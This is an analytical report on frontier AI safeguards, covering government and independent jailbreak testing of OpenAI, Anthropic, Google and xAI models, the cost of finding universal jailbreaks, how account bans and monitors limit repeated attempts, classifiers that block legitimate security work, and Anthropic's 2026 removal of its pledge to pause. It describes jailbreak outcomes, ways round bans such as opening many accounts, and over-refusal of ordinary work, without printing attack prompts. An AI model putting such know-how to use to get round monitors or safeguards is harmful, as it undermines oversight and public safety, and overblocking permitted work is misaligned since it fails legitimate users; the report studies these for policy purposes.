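AISI later tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. It spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had what OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls "a configuration issue".

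OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other outside testing campaigns, but this doesn't show whether it blocked AISI's. OpenAI had done much of what the White House and Seoul commitments call for by giving a government body access and reporting an unflattering result. Neither set of commitments required it to delay the release until the testers had checked the fix.

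Six hours is a fairly long time for an attack outside biology. In 2025, Davies reported that bypassing one model's safeguards took about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Strong protection may therefore have spread to cybersecurity, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and requests were different.

OpenAI tested the safeguards of the next model, GPT-5.6, much more heavily. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the model for more than a month. OpenAI says that before it released the model in July 2026, it fixed everything they found.

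The automated search shows how much such a fix can help. OpenAI applied the best jailbreak it had found to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can require hundreds of actions. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced performance. With the early safeguards turned on, the attacker succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that figure fell to 0%.

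That result applies to one attack. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing up to launch, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks. Blocking known jailbreaks, even with a great deal of computing, had not made new ones rare enough to stop an expert team for long.

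OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make them hard to find. Its framework doesn't require safeguards to be unbreakable, so a model can pass even if testers broke its safeguards in every round. Readers who took the promise to mean that nobody could extract dangerous help would think OpenAI had broken it. If the promise was only that such help would be hard to get, readers would need to know how hard to judge whether OpenAI kept it, and the framework leaves that open.

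OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, including over longer tasks. OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked and ran new automated attacks. The much higher refusal rate it published for Astra supports this finding. These comparisons show that OpenAI's models have improved, but a customer or regulator could not use them to tell whether Astra is better protected than a competitor's model.

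### Four models under the same conditions

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to provide that comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It objected that developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions and estimated the cost of bypassing each one's safeguards.

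FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically assembles attacks from known components, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

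| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weaker models. Some components of these jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. All four models come from companies that signed the Seoul commitments, but the commitments set no common standard, so signing does not guarantee similar protection. One signatory sold a model that cost $58 to break, while two others sold models that probably cost more than $14,000 to break.

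FAR.AI and AISI simulated different attackers and got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, while AISI found one in every round. FAR.AI's headline prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort and relies on the toolkit to search for jailbreaks, whereas AISI used specialists who could see inside the safeguards. FAR.AI also published its results after the launch, by which time OpenAI had worked to block the attacks that AISI reported.

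An attacker might therefore be able to spend less than these prices. At an illustrative rate of $300 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,800, far less than $14,000, though an outside expert would probably need longer than AISI did. FAR.AI also found that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, and it deliberately left out some attacks. Its results are better evidence that two of the models had weak safeguards than that the other two had strong ones.

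Even so, the two stronger results are an achievement. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and has worked on this kind of security for a decade, was until recently "fairly bearish" about defending models against people determined to cause harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Safeguards that withstand several hundred thousand automated prompts would stop many people who lack the skill or patience to go further.

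FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand, and includes only those that some developer already has a working defence against. A company that fell short therefore couldn't claim that the technology didn't exist, only that it hadn't installed it or that doing so would burden users too much. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to examine more closely.

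This would fill a gap in the safety frameworks, where each company sets its own pass mark. But developers could train their classifiers on the published attacks and remain weak against others. FAR.AI's practice of holding some attacks back and its plan to raise the standard over time both help with this problem, though no company has to adopt the standard.

### Refusing harmful requests without refusing everything

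A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but also useless. The Safety Index, launched in December 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore tries to account for both jailbreak resistance and usefulness. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a set of 56 models and five tests. Four of the tests are public (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The company built the fifth to check whether models still refuse when common jailbreaks are used.

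Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The index combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. As a hypothetical example, if refusals counted twice as much in a weighted average, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.3. A model that refused all the harmful requests but answered only 60% of the harmless ones would score lower, at 86.7.

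The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer. This choice makes the scores easier to defend, but it excludes the hardest part of cybersecurity, where the same request may come from an attacker or from someone trying to stop one. Artificial Analysis developed the index's initial list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also make models.

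Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety classifiers, because a motivated person could do the same. Such a person could also remove the model's refusals, so even a high score would not mean that an open-weight model was hard to misuse.

The index and the leaderboard measure different things. A business choosing a chatbot mostly wants to know how it responds to ordinary users and common tricks, which the index measures. A government worried about a few determined attackers learns more from the cost or time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

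### Why a 99% success rate can fail

Developers often report the percentage of attempts that a safeguard blocks. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is just under 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

| Share of attempts blocked | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
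|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A company can limit an attacker's attempts by closing accounts. Cutting the number of attempts to a tenth has roughly the same effect as making each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker fails 99 times on average before the first success, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice. If the company bans the account after 10 attempts, the attacker's chance of success with that account stays below 10%.

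The ban helps only if new accounts are hard to get. An attacker who opens 10 accounts and makes 10 attempts with each again has 100 attempts and a 63% chance. Identity checks, payment records and systems that link related accounts therefore matter almost as much as the classifier.

Bans are even more effective against a project with many steps. If an attacker needs 20 answers and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, getting them all takes 2,000 attempts on average. At 10 attempts per account, that means 200 accounts. OpenAI relies on this reasoning in biology. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help and is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. Its account reviews can lead to closer monitoring, tighter restrictions or a ban. OpenAI calls this a "coarse tool" because some of the people it flags are doing legitimate defensive work.

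Real attempts are not independent, however. Attackers learn from failures, which raises their chances over time. The assumption fails completely for a universal jailbreak, which keeps working until the company finds it. Detection failures are not independent either. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. If its misses were independent, someone making three such cyber requests would go undetected less than 1% of the time, but a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may get past it all three times.

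A percentage also depends on which attempts the company counts. After Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, according to The Decoder. That is good evidence that Anthropic repaired the fault, but it doesn't mean the classifier would stop 99% of attempts by people who knew about the repair and tried other methods.

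### What classifiers cost ordinary users

AISI associates recent progress with defences including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which the company trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Davies's team reported attacks on the classifiers to Anthropic, and the two organisations fixed the weaknesses together. The classifiers made jailbreaking harder but not impossible.

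The main drawback of these safeguards is that they block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the requests they caught would be harmless. Suppose the rate was 4%, or 40,000 out of every million sessions. If one session in a thousand was dangerous, at most 1,000 of those 40,000 interruptions would have been justified, and at least 39,000 would have affected honest users. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the true share would have to be more than 2%, twenty times higher, before most interruptions could be correct.

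Anthropic reduces the harm to honest users by passing blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so users get a weaker answer instead of none. OpenAI similarly lets users easily retry blocked requests on less capable models.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some legitimate security work. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups, ranging from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign uses such as fixing known faults. The second group contains high-risk work that security professionals do every day, including authorised attempts to break into a client's network. Until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking, it intends Fable 5's classifiers to block all requests in this group. The classifiers also block a large fraction of the third, lower-risk group as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

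Anthropic can widen or narrow this margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifier it introduced after the Amazon report interfered with harmless coding and debugging more often, although users had already complained that the model was too restrictive. Anthropic put safety ahead of convenience in this case, but only after the US government had intervened. A company under ordinary commercial pressure has a reason to narrow the margin again, and outsiders would find it hard to tell an improved classifier from a more permissive one unless the company published how often the classifier blocks harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones.

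OpenAI's published biology results show how its models trade off refusing dangerous requests against answering harmless ones. GPT-5.5 responded safely to 95.8% of severe biological requests and wrongly refused 8.3% of harmless ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 94.3% and 1.1%. So the newer model was much more useful to biologists but slightly more willing to help with dangerous work. OpenAI relies on separate monitors to catch what the model lets through.

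Access programmes are another way to keep safeguards from blocking legitimate work. Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement of two versions with different safeguards. Professionals can then do work that the public version would block, but the protection depends partly on how well Anthropic checks the people it admits.

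### Does a jailbreak show that the promise was empty?

Fable 5 also prompted the main dispute over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and soon afterwards a hacker claimed to have broken it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) gives the critics' view that this was supposed to be the safe version, yet people bypassed its restrictions within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak.

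On 12 June, in response to the Amazon report, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. Anthropic disagreed with the order, describing the problem as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Fable returned about two weeks later with the new classifier.

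Anthropic argued that the bypass had not given anyone a new ability. In a passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, the company said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws Fable had found in the Amazon report. If so, an attacker would have gained little by jailbreaking Fable. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, but others could repeat it.

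AISI similarly warns that its own results show whether a model complies with harmful requests, but not whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. A jailbroken model might give a wrong protocol, or a correct one that requires years of laboratory experience, so the number of jailbreaks in a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks that takes this into account. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four factors: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe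 in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A common scale would make disputes like the one over Fable easier to settle, and Anthropic has asked for criticism of its draft. But Anthropic's own products would be graded on the scale. Under the draft, a jailbreak also counts as less serious when other models already offer the same help. That is reasonable for judging how much harm one model adds, but it doesn't lessen the harm to the victim of an attack. If every company reasoned this way, each could excuse its weak safeguards by citing the others'. Competitor clauses in safety frameworks carry the same risk.

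The testers also had help that real attackers don't have, which critics tend to overlook. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning, see the exact wording of the rules and watch the classifiers' decisions as they happened. Companies give testers these advantages so that they find faults quickly, so "broken within hours" in a system card does not mean that a member of the public could break the safeguards that fast.

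This reply has limits too. One skilled person can publish a jailbreak that many unskilled people can use, at least until the company reacts. FAR.AI also broke two of the four models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an automated toolkit and public components for less than $300. The point about expert access is a good defence of models that only experts have broken, but it doesn't apply to these two as they were when FAR.AI tested them.

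### How long safeguards can delay misuse

A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it delays widespread misuse by, say, six months. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a new ability, or expect it, and when malicious people can use it in practice. During that time, software companies can repair flaws, governments can tighten rules, and hospitals or laboratories can prepare.

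The critics' best reply is that attackers can choose their model. Someone whom Claude refuses may try Grok next. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole system therefore depends heavily on the weakest frontier models that attackers can access. If three companies spend heavily on safeguards and a fourth does not, attackers can use the fourth company's model, and the public doesn't get the full benefit of the other companies' spending.

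This holds only for abilities that the weaker model has. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 would not help an attacker who needed something only Astra could do. An ability is only as well protected as the most poorly defended model that has it, so strong safeguards on the most capable model matter most while it is ahead and lose their value as rivals catch up, unless the rivals install similar protection.

In cybersecurity, closed models have had a short lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures give a rough upper limit on how long a closed model's safeguards can delay misuse, since attackers can switch to an open-weight model once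 one catches up. The limit could be longer in other fields, and a new ability might spread sooner if someone stole the closed model's weights.

Four months is long enough to repair many important programs if developers give defenders access first, but it is a short time to replace old equipment in a power station or build a stockpile of vaccines. OpenAI justified the broad release of GPT-5.6 partly by saying that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. The company warned that this advantage might shrink as offensive abilities improved.

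Researchers have also looked for ways to protect open-weight models. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective, but might not withstand further training by someone determined to restore the missing knowledge. Until a method can withstand such training, the only reliable way for the developer of a frontier open-weight model to give defenders more time is to publish the weights later.

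## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its removal in 2026

Outsiders cannot test a company's promise to stop work until the company has a reason to stop, whereas they can test a safeguard by attacking it. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023 and removed it on 24 February 2026, without having announced a pause under it. The company has published every version of the policy, so readers can compare the versions to see what it gave up at each step.

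### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) based version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The policy covered only catastrophes directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Models at this level | Main protections |
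|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Those that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2 | Refusal training, usage rules, security against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat, and expert red-teaming before release |
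| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic said that following these levels committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

Anthropic planned to test its models whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The company aimed to have the tests trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

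If a model triggered the warning before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, Anthropic would resume training only after it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

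Anthropic called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it could lower a model's ASL if defences improved, but not because other companies' language models were just as dangerous. Anthropic wrote that the fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The policy made one exception: in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop, Anthropic might substantially loosen the restrictions after consulting governments. Anthropic could also amend the policy at any time, including by removing the pause commitment, with its board's approval and after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company.

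### Looser terms in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic kept the pause commitment in October 2024 but gave itself a much broader exception. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections, and if that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the overall risk. It promised to acknowledge that overall risk and to press the US government for regulation. The exception closely resembled the excuse that Anthropic had rejected a year earlier.

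Version 2.0 also allowed interim measures if the full ASL-3 protections were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

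Anthropic relaxed its testing rules in the same revision, partly because it had not fully kept the old ones. In its update log, it admitted four shortfalls, including finishing some tests three days late and not designing the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, which it said nobody could yet estimate with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had made its models meaningfully less safe, and a three-day delay is trivial. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing or clarifying the policy's text.

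The next revision, in March 2025, strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened others. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split the threshold for automated AI research into two. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Two months later it put ASL-3 into effect without having defined the ASL-4 protections.

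Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at ASL-3. The only change the company recorded was to the security standard this model would have to meet. The standard had required protection against all employees except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them, and defined them as people who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request it. The standard still required protection against employees without such access.

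Anthropic's main fear at this level was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. But a single thief could publish them. Anthropic may be right that this is unlikely, but the standard no longer covers the people with the easiest route to the weights.

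A company may well find faults in a standard just before applying it, because its staff study the wording most closely then. The timing also fits the argument from competition, according to which a company will loosen a rule when its own model is about to trigger it. Anthropic has published nothing that establishes whether it could have met the earlier standard on time.

### The old and new wording

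Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. The table compares it with version 2.2, the last to contain the pause commitment.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | To carry out Anthropic's own plans whatever others do, and to promote stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
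| Required safeguards not ready | Equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; a pause in training models at least as capable | No general duty to pause; delay in two competitive situations |
| Security against state attackers | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic plans research projects on extreme security |
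| AI that can do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level | Threshold removed |
| Rivals with weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic has no duty to adopt the stricter recommendations |

The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the world needs from what it promises to do. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. This would probably require security near Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and share policy advice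 on the most worrying threats. It aims to advance the stricter measures through research and lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic dropped a promise about future models, the part of the old policy most likely to burden it heavily. It did not weaken its existing protections, and it promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 measures, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It also introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments.

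### When Anthropic would still delay

The competitor clause is now an appendix with three scenarios, and Anthropic promises to delay in two of them. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. This delay lasts until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

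In the third scenario, a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could install at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

These conditions leave out the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and either at least one has weak protections or Anthropic cannot tell whether any does. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence that any given one is careful. If the chances are independent, it will have such evidence about all five only 33% of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

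"Highly capable" covers only models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic currently judges this by AI research alone. A model that crossed a biological threshold but not this one would trigger neither promise to delay.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. This matters most when evidence about rivals is poor, because uncertainty was once a reason to keep the safeguards and now releases Anthropic from its duty to delay.

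Anthropic partly replaced the pledge with an approval requirement. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Previously, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could make the decision and then inform the board and the Trust.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic has revised the new policy more often than the old one.

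| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
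| 3.4 | 8 July | Stricter test for automated AI research; fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the listed scenarios. This language, added in version 3.1, does not commit Anthropic to pausing, so it does not restore even part of the earlier pledge. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause.

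Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving people outside management a new power. The new biological threshold in version 3.3 is harder to classify, because a model must provide more help to meet it but the weapon can be less destructive. Anthropic previously asked whether a model could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now asks whether the model could replace the rare specialists such a team would need, and it counts weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19.

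The threshold for automated AI research matters most, because it determines which models are "highly capable" and therefore when Anthropic promises to delay. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set it at the point where AI doubled the rate of progress the company would expect without AI's help. A model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Version 3.4 added that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much to the research.

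Suppose AI tools kept progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have fallen to half that. This could have crossed the threshold under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4. Anthropic says it made the change to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. That explanation is sensible, but the change makes the delay promises apply later than they otherwise might.

### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

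In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that it had expected capability thresholds to provide clear moments to warn other companies and governments, but the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A lengthy laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

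The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, and complained that US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the requirements at the higher levels, citing RAND's judgement that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

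Anthropic argued in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, made a similar case in an interview with TIME. Anthropic removed the commitment in anticipation of this problem, but admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen".

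The 2024 competitor clause already dealt with much of that problem, since it would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a careless rival reached a threshold. Competition therefore doesn't fully explain why Anthropic had to remove the pause commitment. One reason not to rely on the clause, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company that wanted to use it would have an incentive to argue that its own models added little to the danger even when they added a lot.

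Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, gave an explanation that depends less on competition. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the next thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky argued that, under the old rule, declaring that a model had crossed one would have required security that the company could not achieve in that time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff would therefore have had a constant incentive to argue that the model was still below the threshold, or that the protections were good enough.

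Events just before the rewrite make this plausible. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it deleted the threshold. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although by its own assessment it did not have to, so the deletion saved it little work.

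Karnofsky's point is a strong reason not to let a company decide when its own expensive rule applies, but a weaker reason to remove the rule. Instead of removing the consequence of crossing a threshold, Anthropic could have let someone else judge whether a model had crossed it. Version 3.0 still has a threshold that triggers delays and outside review, and Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed it, so some of the same pressure remains.

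Karnofsky also contends that the old policy worked well where its goals were ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 requirements led many parts of the company to cooperate on classifiers, and he believes Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks in biology. He is less sure that this was worth all the effort. FAR.AI's later tests, in which Claude Fable 5 was one of two models that withstood an automated attack, support the claim about resistance but cannot show that the policy caused it.

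### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the week of the rewrite, the press was also reporting a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use of its models, so it is reasonable to ask whether the government pushed Anthropic into dropping the commitment.

This is unlikely, because Anthropic governs what customers may do with its models through a separate document, its Usage Policy, and removing the pause commitment did not allow the military to do anything that Anthropic had previously refused. The rewrite also would have taken longer than a week, since it came with a first risk report and a roadmap, and Karnofsky had shown drafts to people outside the project. He said he wished the change had come much sooner.

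Anthropic published the policy in the same week as the dispute, which is weak evidence that one caused the other. The dispute may have affected the timing. Anthropic named the political climate as one of its reasons, but it was referring to the lack of safety regulation, not to demands from the military.

### Had Anthropic presented the policy as binding?

Some critics objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic had led them to believe about the old one. In an online debate about the change, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast. The critic said these employees had contrasted it with vaguer promises and had never suggested that it depended on what other companies did. Another critic said people had made career decisions based on the commitment.

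Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and could not recall hearing such promises himself. He said he had always expected the first version to change radically, and that his earlier writing on such policies had discussed escape clauses. He also said a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of the project, but he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of being a unilateral commitment.

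Nobody can check the private conversations, but the documents mostly support the critics. Anthropic called the ASL-3 requirements binding in version 1.0 and told the British government in 2023 that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". Its submission, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. After October 2024 the policy included the competitor clause, but in a footnote. The opening summary of the May 2025 version still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

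Anthropic and its critics also seem to have meant different things by "binding". Anthropic could truthfully say that it had to follow the policy while it was in force. The critics took "binding" to mean that the company would not change the rule when it became inconvenient. Only a promise not to change the rule would restrain a company under pressure, and Anthropic had never given up its power to amend the policy.

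Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people think the commitment was binding. They were less troubled than others by its removal, partly because they had already doubted that the company would pause. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought it was better to revise the commitment openly than to break it silently.

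Anthropic can fairly defend how it made the change, since it gave notice, published both texts and explained its reasons, so nobody had to discover a violation. But that openness does not restore what the pledge was for. Williams and Freund note that, under the pledge, releasing a model without adequate protections would have exposed Anthropic to an accusation of breaking its word, and a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. A risk report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable and then justified going ahead would have much less effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's framework, will loosen theirs without adding the new risk reports.

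### A flaw in the rule, or in making it alone?

Anthropic kept some of its voluntary commitments, so the case does not show that such rules always fail. It built the ASL-3 protections it had promised and activated them in May 2025, before it could prove that they were necessary. The classifiers cost money and annoyed customers, yet Anthropic has kept them and promised not to weaken them. It dropped the requirement to pause, which could have stopped its main business for years. Hermle and Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their frameworks once the frameworks became inconvenient, and they were right about this part of the policy.

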